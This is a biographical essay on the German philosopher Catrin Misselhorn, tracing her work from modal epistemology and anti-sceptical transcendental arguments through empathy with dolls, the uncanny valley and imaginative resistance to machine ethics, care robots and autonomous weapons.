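# Catrin Misselhorn: a professional biography, from modal metaphysics to machine ethics

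## Studies in Tübingen and early work on knowledge of what is possible

Catrin Misselhorn (born in Stuttgart in 1970) is a German philosopher best known for her work on machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can and should have the capacity to make moral decisions. She has been professor of philosophy at the University of Göttingen since 2019, and on 1 December 2026 she joined the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), which advises the federal government and parliament. The council's announcement, *Catrin Misselhorn in den Deutschen Ethikrat berufen*, lists artificial intelligence and the ethics of robots and machines as her main current subjects. Her first publications, however, were in the theory of knowledge and dealt with how anyone can know what is possible, given that we only observe what is actual.

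Misselhorn studied at the University of Tübingen and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill from 1991 to 1998, according to her University of Göttingen staff page, *Prof. Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*. She took her doctorate in Tübingen in 2003 and her habilitation there in 2010. By then she was also working on aesthetics. A German doctorate requires the candidate to write and publish a thesis. The habilitation is a further qualification, usually a second large piece of research, that traditionally comes before a full professorship. A chair (*Lehrstuhl*) is a full professorship with its own staff, including assistants who teach and do research while working towards their next qualification.

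In Tübingen Misselhorn was assistant to Manfred Frank, whose books listed on Suhrkamp's *Manfred Frank* deal with subjectivity and self-consciousness. It is hard to tell how far he shaped her early work. The Kantian side of its questions is close to his interests, but she argued mostly with English-language analytic philosophers, and the reference list of her 2003 paper with Thomas Grundmann contains nothing by Frank.

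### The problem of modal justification

In 2005 she published her first book, *Wirkliche Möglichkeiten – Mögliche Wirklichkeiten. Grundriss einer Theorie modaler Rechtfertigung* (roughly, "Real Possibilities, Possible Realities: Outline of a Theory of Modal Justification"). It is very probably her doctoral thesis in print, since it appeared two years after her doctorate and has the same subject as her papers from that time.

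A modal claim is a claim about what is possible, impossible or necessary, rather than about what is actually the case. Modal justification is whatever entitles someone to believe such a claim. Suppose a woman knows that a cup is on a table because she sees it there. She also believes that the cup could have been on the shelf at this very moment, but she can't see that, because there is no cup on the shelf. She may remember that it was on the shelf yesterday, but that is another fact about where the cup actually was, and she still has to infer from it where the cup could have been now.

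Water is the harder example. Chemists discovered that water is H2O. Many philosophers since Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* would add that water could not have been anything else. On this view, a liquid with a different composition would not have been water, however similar it looked and tasted. Experiments show what actual samples consist of, but no chemist has examined a merely possible liquid, so the justification for this second claim must come at least partly from another source.

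This question belongs only partly to metaphysics, and "modal epistemology" would be the more exact label. Modal metaphysics is the study of what possibility and necessity are, for instance whether they belong to the world or only to our descriptions of it. The book's subtitle points to a question about justification, and the library record IxTheo's *Misselhorn, Catrin 1970-* gives her main fields as theory of knowledge and philosophy of science. The difficulty still comes from metaphysics, because Misselhorn was a realist who held that what is possible does not depend on what we can think. That view requires an explanation of how thinking could tell us what is possible.

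One candidate for the missing source is a priori justification. Misselhorn contributed to the collection *The A Priori and its Role in Philosophy*, in which Kompa, Nimtz and Suhm discuss the term. On their working definition, someone knows a thing a priori if she knows it and her entitlement to believe it does not rest on experience. She may have needed experience to acquire the concepts, as a child does to learn what "nine" means, but experience cannot be part of her evidence.

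In *Transcendental Arguments and Realism* (2003), Grundmann and Misselhorn cite Misselhorn's 1999 paper "The Turn Towards a priori Justification", along with Laurence BonJour's *In Defense of Pure Reason*, as a defence of the view that at least some modal intuitions are purely a priori. They use "modal intuitions" to mean intuitions through which we learn which worlds are metaphysically possible, meaning which worlds could have been actual.

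### The argument with Thomas Grundmann

Grundmann, a colleague in Tübingen, had published a critique of analytic transcendental philosophy in 1994. He and Misselhorn use modal intuitions to argue against scepticism about the external world in a joint paper, published in a Clarendon Press volume edited by Hans-Johann Glock.

A transcendental argument starts from something about our minds that even a sceptic accepts, then claims that this would be impossible unless something the sceptic doubts were also true. Kant's Refutation of Idealism has become the model for many philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* reconstructs it this way: I am aware of my thoughts and sensations as coming one after another. To be aware of such an order, I must be aware of something that lasts through it. I find no lasting self when I look inward, and my impressions vanish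 as they come, so what lasts must be an object outside me.

Grundmann and Misselhorn list four features of such arguments. A philosopher can justify the premises by introspection or a priori, without experience of the external world. The sceptic cannot reject these premises. The argument identifies necessary conditions of thought or experience. Its conclusion entails truths about the external world.

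The last feature sits badly with the others, as Barry Stroud pointed out in 1968. If the premises only concern how we think, how can a conclusion about an independent world follow from them? Perhaps all we can show is that we must *believe* in outer objects. Kant's own way out was idealism: the world we know depends in some manner on the conditions of our knowing it, which closes the gap but costs us the objectivity of that knowledge. P. F. Strawson, in his later work, settled for less and argued only that certain beliefs hang together, so that nobody can think self-consciously without taking there to be physical objects. To a realist this is thin comfort, since a belief that we cannot give up may still be false. Grundmann and Misselhorn try to keep both the realism and the ambitious conclusion, and for that they need an additional premise, a bridge from mind to world. Their argument has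 six steps:

1. I have perceptual beliefs about the external world.
2. Necessarily, such beliefs are for the most part true. (This is the bridge principle.)
3. So, necessarily, my own perceptual beliefs are for the most part true.
4. Perception is a reliable method if and only if perceptual beliefs are for the most part true.
5. A reliable method gives prima facie justification to the beliefs that rest on it, that is, justification that stands unless something counts against it.
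6. So, necessarily, my perceptual beliefs have prima facie justification.

Introspection justifies the opening premise, and the authors take steps 4 and 5 to be true by definition. The argument therefore depends on the bridge principle, which at first seems impossible to justify. If the principle were true by definition, the sceptic's stories about evil demons and brains in vats would be contradictions, and it would be odd that so many intelligent readers had failed to notice. Treating it as true by definition would also conflict with realism, which holds that our evidence never logically guarantees that we are right. If the principle is instead a substantive claim, observation cannot support it without circularity, because the reliability of observation is the point at issue. A priori reflection seems no safer, since a demon who can deceive us about tables can presumably also deceive us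 about necessary truths.

The way out is to examine what the sceptic himself has to assume. He says that I might be a brain in a vat. If he means only that the story contains no contradiction, he has said nothing alarming. That much follows from the ordinary view that justification is fallible, and if it were enough to destroy justification, "fallible justification" would be a contradiction in terms. So he has to mean that the world could really have been that way, and only modal intuition entitles him to claim this. A sceptic who rejects modal intuition as unreliable therefore undermines his own argument.

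I think this is the cleverest part of the paper, but a sceptic could reply that he only borrows the method from his opponents. If their way of telling what is possible implies that they know nothing, that is a problem for them, and he need not believe in the method himself.

Grundmann and Misselhorn then have to show what modal intuition supports. Their account of it is probably the nearest thing in the paper to a theory of modal justification. On this account, a person's evidence that something is possible is that they find it conceivable, and their evidence that it is necessary is that they find its opposite inconceivable. Grundmann and Misselhorn treat conceivability as a fallible guide to possibility, not as the same thing. To make it more reliable, they add two constraints beyond logical consistency.

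One constraint is determinacy, which means that I must be able to imagine a fully specified world in which the claim is true. They take an example from Stephen Yablo, Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. To conceive of its being false, I would have to imagine the counterexample together with the details of its proof, and I cannot do that without such a proof, however easy it may seem. The other constraint is explanatory coherence. The imagined world may have laws quite unlike ours, but some laws must explain what happens in it. If a property in it remains a mystery, I have no right to call the world possible.

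They use these tools to defend content externalism, the thesis that what a mental state is about depends on its causal links to things outside the mind. They avoid the best-known argument for it, Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a twin earth where a different liquid plays the part of water, because it covers only some concepts and the intuitions behind it may simply echo a theory of meaning that the reader already holds. They ask us instead to imagine a world in which thoughts are about objects without any causal connection to them. Something else would then have to make a thought about a cup be about that cup. Resemblance is not enough, since an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand has not represented Churchill (this example is also Putnam's), and the brain state that stands for blue is presumably not blue. One might say that some unknown, non-causal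 property makes the connection, but this leaves unexplained how thoughts in the imagined world are about objects, so that world fails the test of determinacy.

The causal link must leave room for error, since if only a cow could cause the thought "cow", nobody could mistake a horse for one. On this account, content therefore depends on the causes that were typical while the thinker was learning to use the representation. This implies that her perceptual beliefs must have been mostly true in that period. Massive error can come later, but it cannot last, because the content of her beliefs would gradually shift to fit the new causes.

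Grundmann and Misselhorn respond to the obvious objection that the brain in the vat seems conceivable in vivid detail. They argue that these details describe the computer and the nutrient solution but do not explain how the brain's beliefs come to be about trees and houses. They conclude that the sceptic's supposed modal intuition is only the logical point that evidence does not entail truth.

This answer works better against some brain-in-a-vat scenarios than others. The authors concede that a person who grew up normally and whose brain was then put in a vat would have mostly false beliefs for a time. The earlier, normal causes explain the content of those beliefs, so this scenario seems to pass both of their tests, and it is the one that should worry an adult reader. They can still reply that perception is reliable in the long run and that the victim's beliefs, though false, therefore have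 prima facie justification. But this reply depends heavily on step 5, which is much more contestable than a definition. As Kompa and colleagues explain, philosophers disagree about whether a belief need only be reliable or whether the believer must also be able to produce or recognise reasons for it, and the reply will not do much to reassure someone who demands reasons.

A related worry about the opening premise is that if the content of beliefs depends on the environment, people might have to examine their environment to find out what they believe. The paper replies that whatever fixes the content of a belief also fixes the content of the person's thought about that belief, so the two always match. A sceptic who responds by denying that anyone has beliefs commits what the paper calls "cognitive suicide", because he could no longer claim anything. The paper also rejects the charge that a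 necessary tie between belief and truth tacitly implies idealism, since it makes beliefs depend on the world, whereas idealism makes the world depend on the mind.

Grundmann and Misselhorn are satisfied that their argument is transcendental in two respects, since it deals with necessary conditions of belief and reaches a conclusion about the world. They are less sure that its premises are independent of experience. If we learn that water is necessarily H2O only by first learning that it is actually H2O, perhaps all modal intuitions draw on knowledge of the actual world. The bridge principle would then rest on perception, and the argument would be circular. They think it would keep its force even so, because the sceptic needs modal intuitions as much as they do. They stay neutral on whether such intuitions are ever purely a priori, which is a retreat from the position Misselhorn had defended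 on her own in 1999.

They also do not claim that the premises can withstand every sceptic. They have shown at most that the sceptic cannot reject modal intuition as a method, and he might one day find a genuine intuition that counts against the bridge principle. So they call the result an ambitious anti-sceptical argument rather than an "ambitious transcendental argument". That seems a fair description, subject to the reservation about recent vats.

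### Testimony and the a priori

Misselhorn kept working on these subjects after the book. In 2008 she published a paper on Kant and modal intuitions, and in 2009 "Two Types of A Priori Warrant in Content Preservation" appeared in the collection by Kompa and colleagues. The collection grew out of three conferences that a research network on a priori justification organised in 2006 and 2007 with funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG). The collection lists Misselhorn as a lecturer in Tübingen.

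Her paper there is about what we learn from other people. The editors' introduction gives a useful example, though for a different purpose. Jones calculates that nine squared is 81, and Smith learns this by asking Jones, who is generally reliable. Both know the same thing, but it seems wrong to say that Smith knows it a priori. Tyler Burge's "acceptance principle" makes this less clear. According to Burge, a person who understands a statement presented to her as true is entitled a priori to accept it, unless she has strong reasons not to.

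Misselhorn finds two conflicting defences of this principle in Burge's writings. The first is that we may accept what others tell us because doing so is reliable. The second is that the principle is part of what it is to be rational. She rejects the first and finds the second more promising, but is not satisfied with how Burge develops it. Her own proposal starts from the idea that a rational person works at clarifying her own concepts, which she argues essentially depends on communicating with other speakers.

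As in the paper with Grundmann, an entitlement is supposed to follow from a condition for thinking at all, but reliability is no longer central. The proposal also has a gap. I plausibly need other people to find out what I mean by "justice" or "cause", but this need for conversation does not obviously give me a right to believe what I hear in it, since I can learn a great deal about my concepts from an opponent whose every statement I doubt.

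## Research on emotion, imagination and art, 2005 to 2011

Misselhorn moved into aesthetics while she was still publishing on a priori knowledge. Her paper *Ästhetische Erfahrung und die Perspektive der ersten Person* ("Aesthetic Experience and the First-Person Perspective", 2005) came out the same year as her book on modal justification. The paper's subject was close to Manfred Frank's interests.

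On 1 March 2007 she began a Feodor Lynen fellowship, through which the Humboldt Foundation sends researchers from Germany to work with hosts abroad. Her hosts in Geneva were the philosopher Kevin Mulligan and the political scientist Jan-Erik Lane, and her hosts in Paris were Joëlle Proust of the Institut Jean Nicod and Jacques Bouveresse of the Collège de France. Her project covered aesthetic experience, aesthetic emotions and the novelist Robert Musil, on whom Bouveresse had written. In Geneva she worked at the Center of Affective Sciences, which studies emotion.

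Her 2010 habilitation was on aesthetic experience, according to the biographical note in her essay *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids*. A career summary from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) lists several visiting and substitute professorships in 2011, including ones at the University of Zurich and the Humboldt University of Berlin. A substitute professor covers the duties of a chair that is vacant or whose holder is on leave.

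### Feeling with things that feel nothing

Misselhorn's best-known paper from these years, *Empathy with Inanimate Objects and the Uncanny Valley* (2009), is about robots and dolls, but it draws on the philosophy of pictures and film. Most people feel compassion when they see someone beat a child but not when they see someone beat a computer. If the object being beaten looks somewhat human, however, they feel uneasy, even though they know it feels nothing. Misselhorn asks how this is possible.

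She cites an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues, a variation on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. Participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-animated woman when she failed at a language task. All of them knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real, but those who saw and heard her still tended to react, behaviourally and physiologically, as if she were a real person.

A common definition of empathy rules such cases out. According to Elliott Sober and David Wilson, I empathise with your sadness only if you are sad, I believe that you are, and this causes me to feel sad for you. The first two conditions are not met with a doll, because it is not sad and anyone who knows what dolls are does not believe that it is.

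Misselhorn argues that requiring a belief is too strict even for empathy between human beings. Seeing someone in tears can make us sad before we have formed any belief about that person, and small children respond to other people's feelings before they can form beliefs about them. She therefore adds a second form of empathy, taken from Heidi Maibom, which requires only that seeing what another person does causes the feeling. In the essay on androids, she traces this idea to the German philosopher and psychologist Theodor Lipps (1851–1914). Lipps thought that seeing an expression triggers an unconscious "inner imitation", in which the viewer's body represents what it is like to make that expression.

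A doll's smile doesn't literally express anything, though, so nobody can literally perceive happiness in it. Misselhorn's own definition therefore includes the imagination. Someone empathises with an object's *imagined* emotion if she imaginatively perceives something the object does, such as smiling or flinching, and this perception causes her to feel that emotion for the object.

Misselhorn bases her account of imaginative perception on Kendall Walton's theory of pictures, which she finds a better model than pretence, daydreaming or mental imagery. A child who holds a banana to her ear pretends that it is a telephone, but it does not look like one to her. An office worker at the window may imagine going out tonight, but this has nothing to do with what she sees in the street. And we do not call up a mental picture of a human being when we look at a doll. Walton holds that a person who looks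 at a painting of a mill imagines that her looking at it is seeing a mill. He extends the idea to Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, in which Scottie dresses Judy up as Madeleine, whom he believes to be dead. When he sees Judy, he imagines seeing Madeleine, and this arouses the emotions he had for Madeleine.

Misselhorn then proposes that the doll's humanlike features trigger the viewer's concept of a human being. The viewer does not apply the concept, since she has no inclination to judge that the doll is human, but it still affects her perception. Seeing the doll feels to some extent like seeing a person. The strength of the effect depends on how many humanlike features there are, how typical they are and how much they stand out. A few striking features can be enough, which is why a rag doll can arouse empathy.

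This explains why knowledge does so little to stop the feeling, since the feeling never depended on a belief. But it assumes that concepts have some felt quality of their own, because otherwise triggering one could not change how a perception feels. Many philosophers deny this. Jerry Fodor, for example, treats concepts as abstract symbols in a "language of thought". Misselhorn replies that on a newer, "embodied" view, concepts share brain activity with perception and action, but she does not defend that view in detail. It is also doubtful whether "imagination" is the right word for something that happens to the viewer without her doing anything. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we measure them, and we would not say that we imagine the difference. Empathy with a doll might be an illusion of this kind, and much of Misselhorn's account of how it arises would still hold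 if we called it one.

In the essay on androids, Misselhorn also draws the moral conclusion that, if seeing an android in distress feels like seeing a human being in distress, someone who is unmoved by the android will fail to respond properly to real suffering. This does not follow from her theory, because the android may trigger the concept of a human too weakly in that person.

### Why near-human figures disturb us

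In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people feel more empathy with a robot the more human it looks, but only up to a point. When the likeness is close but imperfect, empathy suddenly turns to repulsion, and it returns only when the robot is almost indistinguishable from a person. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley and thought that movement makes it deeper. He did not test the idea. Animated films have produced similar reactions. Some viewers found the computer-animated children in *The Polar Express* creepy, and the team behind *Shrek* made Princess Fiona less realistic because she had begun to look unpleasant.

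Misselhorn wants to explain why empathy stops and also why eeriness, rather than indifference, takes its place. She uses the same mechanism as before, pushed to its limit:

1. A very humanlike figure triggers the concept of a human being so strongly that the viewer is about to apply it.
2. The process reaches the threshold at which she would see the figure as human.
3. The application fails, because she does not accept the figure as a human being. The concept switches off, and the process that leads to empathy breaks off with it.
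4. She keeps looking, the same features trigger the concept again, and the cycle repeats very quickly.

Switching between two concepts explains confusion but not eeriness, since a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit also makes us switch and isn't eerie. Misselhorn argues that perceiving a human being comes with a distinctive feeling that something is alive or has a soul. Each time the figure triggers the concept of a human being, we have this feeling about the figure too. When the concept then fails to apply, the feeling stops, and what seemed alive a moment ago seems cold and dead. On her account, the eeriness consists in this alternation.

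In her essay on androids, Misselhorn compares this account with an older dispute. In 1906 the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch attributed the uncanny to doubt about whether a thing is alive, and Sigmund Freud objected that this explanation was too intellectual. Misselhorn replies that in her account the switching happens unconsciously, without the viewer having to wonder about anything, and that the lost feeling of life makes it more than a conceptual confusion.

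The roboticist Karl MacDorman had proposed a rival explanation, that uncanny robots remind us of death. In his experiment, people who had seen a picture of an uncanny robot preferred information that supported their own worldview, which some psychologists regard as a defence against the fear of dying. Misselhorn points out that even if the robot did remind people of death, that would not explain why it is eerie. Many still lifes remind us of death without being eerie, and a dead person's face can look peaceful. Her own theory keeps part of MacDorman's idea, because it holds that the figure seems to die again and again as we look at it.

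David Hanson, who also worked on humanlike robots, thought ugliness was what made them eerie. He made two series of eleven pictures, each passing gradually from an abstract robot to a human face. Viewers' ratings of the first series showed a valley. For the second, he made the intermediate faces more attractive, partly by mixing in a doll like Barbie's partner Ken, and the valley disappeared. Misselhorn objects that this series jumps from a doll to something very humanlike and so skips the critical range. She adds that many people find Hiroshi Ishiguro's androids eerie, although he modelled them on himself and his daughter, neither of whom is ugly. She accepts that attractiveness makes some difference.

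Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues reported a more awkward result in the same year. In *My Robotic Doppelgänger* (2009), they tested two predictions of Mori's hypothesis: that people like a highly realistic android less than a human being, and that they like it even less when it moves. The results supported neither. This weakens the case for Mori's curve more than the case for Misselhorn's mechanism, because she never claimed that every near-human figure falls into the valley, and people can like something they also find a little eerie. But she has less to explain if the valley is rare.

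Ratings alone could also hardly refute her theory. A few striking human features may trigger the concept more strongly than many inconspicuous ones, so almost any pattern of ratings can be made to fit afterwards. Her suggestion about eye movements is more useful. The path of people's gaze over an ambiguous figure changes with what they see in it, so viewers of an uncanny android should show incoherent eye movements. If people who reported eeriness had a steady gaze, that would count against her theory.

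### Cruelty presented as good

A second paper from 2009 also deals with a failure of imagination, this time in readers of fiction. Readers can easily imagine hobbits, and they accept a story's statement that Giselda has given birth to her fourth child. But if the narrator then says, "In killing her baby, Giselda did the right thing", because it was a girl, most readers balk, as the summary of the debate on PhilPapers notes. They can easily imagine a society that *believes* the killing is right, but they resist imagining a world in which it *is* right.

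Richard Moran named this "imaginative resistance" in 1994, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* explains. One question in the debate is whether readers cannot imagine such a world or refuse to. Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that they are mostly unwilling, because they suspect the author of recommending the same morality for real life.

In *Imaginative Resistance*, Misselhorn starts from Moran's distinction between two ways of imagining. We can imagine something hypothetically, by merely supposing that it is true, as in a logic exercise, or dramatically, by taking up a whole perspective with its thoughts, sensations and emotions. Moran attributes resistance mainly to the feelings involved in dramatic imagining. The invented fact about hobbits requires no change in what we feel, but to imagine dramatically that Giselda was right, we would have to feel approval.

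Misselhorn agrees that feelings matter but thinks they cannot explain the resistance by themselves. An emotion is also about something, which it represents in a certain way. She uses Anthony Kenny's notion of a formal object, the general quality that an emotion attributes to whatever it is directed at. The formal object of fear is danger. If a man says he is afraid of a teaspoon, we do not understand him until he tells us what he thinks is dangerous about it. Similarly, an attempt to imagine something emotionally fails if the story does not present it as a believable instance of the emotion's formal object. Applied to Giselda, this would mean that we can approve of the killing only if it can pass for good, and the baby's sex does not make it look good.

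That explains why imagination fails, but not why readers also feel repelled. Misselhorn explains the repulsion by the bodily feelings involved in emotion. Because of these feelings, imagining something emotionally intrudes on us in a way that supposing it does not. In her account of the uncanny valley, too, an imaginative process breaks down and the bad feeling needs a separate explanation.

The best-known difficulty for an account based on emotion is an example from Stephen Yablo. Someone looking for an oval picks up a five-fingered maple leaf, and the narrator declares that it is the oval she needed. Readers cannot go along with this either, though hardly anyone has strong feelings about ovals. Misselhorn could answer that readers merely fail to imagine the leaf as an oval, whereas true resistance includes repulsion. This would save her theory by narrowing the puzzle, but the failure in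 Giselda's case may then be partly explained in the same way, because the facts in the story do not fit the word. Connolly (2023), in *Fictional Resistance and Real Feelings*, also links moral judgements to feelings, but combines this link with Walton's theory of fiction as a game of make-believe.

The puzzle also matters for judging art. In a German paper, *Künstliche Welten – echte Gefühle?* ("Artificial Worlds, Real Feelings?", 2009), Misselhorn asks whether a moral defect can make a work worse as art. She discusses the position that it sometimes can, because it may prevent the audience from responding as the work requires. A farce that depends on our enjoying a humiliation will not be funny if we cannot enjoy it. This position still allows some immoral works to succeed as art.

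### Aesthetic emotion and Robert Musil

These papers are about ordinary emotions such as pity and fear. The English critic Clive Bell believed that art also arouses a distinct aesthetic emotion, which we feel in response to a work's form rather than to the people or events it depicts. Misselhorn examined this idea in "Gibt es eine ästhetische Emotion?" ("Is There an Aesthetic Emotion?"), her contribution to a 2013 collection, and returned to it in *Beauty and Bell's Aesthetic Emotion* (2019).

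In *Kunst und Erfahrung*, the editors Deines, Liptow and Seel explain why the idea is controversial. Symphonies, novels and Marcel Duchamp's "readymades" (ordinary objects exhibited as art) seem to engage such different abilities that it is hard to believe they share one kind of experience. A philosopher who names a special feeling must also say what in the work produces it. Bell's view is hard to reconcile with the argument about the farce, since he thought everyday emotions are irrelevant to a work's value as art.

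Robert Musil (1880–1942), the Austrian novelist who wrote *The Man Without Qualities*, had been part of Misselhorn's fellowship project. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, then turned down an academic post because he thought he could express his philosophical ideas better in novels. The philosopher Bence Nanay gives this as the reason for a special issue of the journal *The Monist*, whose contents appear in *The Philosophy of Robert Musil* (2014). Mulligan wrote about foolishness and stupidity for the issue, and Misselhorn contributed "Musil's Metaphilosophical View".

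Her article is about Musil's view of philosophy. Philosophical naturalists think philosophy should work with the natural sciences, while others regard it as a kind of literature. Misselhorn argues that Musil combined the two views, that he supported the combination with both literary and scientific arguments, and that it is better than the usual version of either. The views are hard to combine because naturalists expect philosophy to produce knowledge, and it is not obvious how a novel about invented people could do that. Misselhorn took up this problem in a French paper on truth in literature (2012) and a German essay on conceptual reflection in literature (2014). The German essay applies to literature the theory that we think with stand-ins derived from perception. This theory is closely related to the embodied view of concepts that she had used to explain empathy with dolls.

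## The Stuttgart chair and the turn to machine ethics, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 Misselhorn took up the chair for philosophy of science and technology at the University of Stuttgart, where she was also director of the Institute of Philosophy. The starting date is not quite certain, because the institute's list of former professors, *Ehemalige professorale Mitglieder des Instituts*, has her in the post from 2011. Christoph Hubig had held the chair until 2009, and Doris Gerber stood in as substitute professor in 2014 and 2015. Misselhorn had written about what people feel towards robots in her 2009 paper on the uncanny valley, and in Stuttgart she turned to what robots do, particularly whether a robot could act morally.

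Two publications from 2013 mark the change. One was "Robots as Moral Agents?", a contribution to a conference volume on robot ethics. The other, written with colleagues for the journal *GeroPsych*, was about social robots in the "fourth age", the last phase of life, when many people become frail. She and her colleagues argued that people value different things at different stages of life, and that old people also differ from one another. Her later design for a care robot starts from these differences. In 2015 she edited *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a volume on how people, groups and machines act together.

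According to KIT, she has also led several externally funded projects on the ethics of assistance systems in care, at work and in education. KIT's summary does not give their dates.

### What makes a machine a moral agent

Misselhorn's main work from the Stuttgart years is *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic Questions of Machine Ethics", 2018), a paperback for specialists and general readers. It reached third place on a non-fiction list run by the weekly *Die Zeit* and two public broadcasters, and a fifth edition came out in 2022. Her University of Göttingen profile lists interviews with newspapers, radio, television and the motoring magazine *ADAC Motorwelt*.

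Most ethics of technology is about how people should handle technologies such as nuclear power, but in machine ethics, as Misselhorn points out, the machine itself is meant to make moral decisions. Her simplest example is whether a robot vacuum cleaner should suck up a ladybird in its path, drive round it or chase it away. Ordinary models cannot make this decision, but developers have built a prototype that spares insects and has an optional "kill button" for spiders.

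An artificial moral agent must first be an agent. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2024), where she looks back on the book, Misselhorn treats agency as a matter of degree along two dimensions, intelligence and autonomy. A system is autonomous in her sense if it works without constant outside control, even if it does not set its own ends. Animals, groups and some machines all fall on this scale, including a chess program, which takes in the position, works out the permitted moves and picks one that helps it win.

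Misselhorn answers the objection that the programmers make the decisions by saying that they cannot predict the chess program's moves and would lose to it. She admits that the software still determines every move, but adds that the laws of nature may also determine everything we do, and we would still call ourselves agents. Unpredictability is not enough to support this argument, since the weather is unpredictable too, but the program's moves, unlike the weather, suit a goal.

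To be a *moral* agent, the system must also recognise what is morally relevant in a situation and respond to it for that reason. Misselhorn takes this standard from the American philosopher James Moor. A cash machine that checks withdrawal limits has its designers' values built into it, but it does not process moral information. Moor calls a system that does process such information an explicit ethical agent. Misselhorn places this kind of agent between two figures in Kant, the person who acts from duty and the shopkeeper who is honest only because honesty is good for business.

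Acting for a reason normally requires a belief and something like a desire, and it is doubtful that machines have either. Misselhorn thinks that states with a similar function are enough, and she calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. She wants a middle way between Daniel Dennett's and Jerry Fodor's theories of mind. Dennett allows us to ascribe beliefs to anything whose behaviour we can best predict that way, which she thinks makes moral agency too easy for machines, while Fodor's language of thought makes it too hard.

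It is not clear that she keeps to the middle position. She imagines a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. She argues that if humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, it would stop being a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret it as one. She seems closer to Dennett here than she intends, because nothing inside the chatbot would have changed.

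Human beings are moral agents in a fuller sense than machines. They are conscious, so they can feel guilt or compassion, and they have free will and can question their own moral standards. A machine applies standards that came from someone else. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*, Misselhorn compares this to the "conventional" stage in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, at which a person follows accepted rules without working out their justification. A machine's morality also covers only the field it was made for.

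Misselhorn therefore holds that machines are not responsible for what they do. In *Roboterethik* (2019), a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, she lists four conditions of responsibility: free will, causal involvement, intention and knowledge of the consequences. Machines do not meet all of them. She regards agency without responsibility as the central mark of AI systems.

The philosopher Jörg Noller wants to give up the sharp division between subjects and objects. In *Artificial Systems* (2022), Misselhorn objects that questions of responsibility arise only for agents, not for impersonal processes. Her objection is a good reason to keep thinking of people as agents, but a weaker reason to think of machines that way, since she holds that machines are never responsible.

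### Reasons for and against building them

Supporters of moral machines often say these are inevitable because the more a machine does unsupervised, the more moral situations it will encounter. Misselhorn agrees that machines will need some morality if we want them to work unsupervised in hospitals or on the roads, but she argues that we can still decide not to use them there.

She is also wary of the idea that moral machines would simply be safer. A care robot that avoided every health risk would have to override its user constantly. A machine that prevents wrongdoing can also do harm. For example, a car's breath tester could keep a woman who has been drinking at home from driving away when her partner becomes violent.

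Some supporters of artificial moral agents claim that such machines would be morally better than humans, because they have no self-interest and do not panic. Misselhorn points out that this ignores biased algorithms. Other philosophers are more favourable to building these machines. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan weigh the arguments on both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly.

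A serious objection to machine ethics is that people disagree about morality, so any machine would impose somebody's moral view on everyone else. Misselhorn accepts, following John Rawls, that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about morality. But she argues that the right morality for a machine depends on whom it affects. A robot that looks after one person at home can follow that person's values. A self-driving car also endangers pedestrians and cyclists who never consented, so it needs rules that bind everyone. She told DWIH New York that she was confident of finding such rules, because Germany has laws on abortion and assisted dying that most people can accept even when they disagree with them morally.

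The reply is convincing for the home but weaker for the road, and Misselhorn has since identified the difficulty herself. Laws on abortion set limits within which people make their own choices, whereas a rule for a car would determine the outcome. Someone who can save only one of two people may choose the child over the pensioner, but a law that required every car to do so would look like age discrimination.

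She ends *Roboterethik* with three principles:

1. Artificial systems should promote people's self-determination and not impair it.
2. They should not decide about the life and death of human beings.
3. Human beings must always keep control and take responsibility for what the machines do.

Whether a moral machine is acceptable therefore depends on its use. In the book, care is the most acceptable use, while there are fundamental objections to moral machines in weapons and cars. Misselhorn thought this question more urgent than superintelligence, which she discusses only because interviewers kept asking about it. In 2018, when the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero was among her main examples of progress, she saw no reason to expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

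### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without human intervention. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an ethics module for such weapons. It would permit an attack only on a legitimate target and only for some military advantage, and would require the weapon to limit suffering and use proportionate means. Arkin expects machines to comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do and so save civilian lives.

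Misselhorn thinks it would be wrong to use these weapons even if he were right. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that killing in war is sometimes permissible. She gives three arguments against using the weapons, both in a 2023 conference paper and in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*.

Robert Sparrow argues that killing in war is permissible only if somebody is responsible for it. If a weapon kills unlawfully, but nobody programmed it to, nobody could have foreseen it and nobody had control once the operation began, then no human is responsible, and neither is the machine. Sparrow calls this a responsibility gap.

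In Arkin's design, the operator must accept responsibility before a mission by entering a name and duty number, and can stop an attack at any time. Misselhorn doubts that this closes the responsibility gap. People cannot watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds. Operators may have no information except what the system gives them, and they know that it has passed many quality checks, so they have little reason to trust their own doubts. It also seems unfair to put the whole burden on the operator when the programmers wrote the algorithms.

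**Human agency.** Alex Leveringhaus values the human ability to refrain from killing. Soldiers have sometimes been unable to shoot an enemy they caught naked, although the laws of war allowed it, because they saw a fellow human being, whereas a machine would fire. Misselhorn objects that mercy is valuable where we are free to show it, but that the ability to refrain would have no value if there were a strict duty to kill. Leveringhaus does not think that compassion is a reason to let a bank robber get away with a hostage, and he treats killing the robber as self-defence on another person's behalf. Misselhorn doubts that defending someone else is like defending oneself. People may spare an attacker who threatens only them, but it is less clear that they may spare the robber if killing him is the only way to save the hostage.

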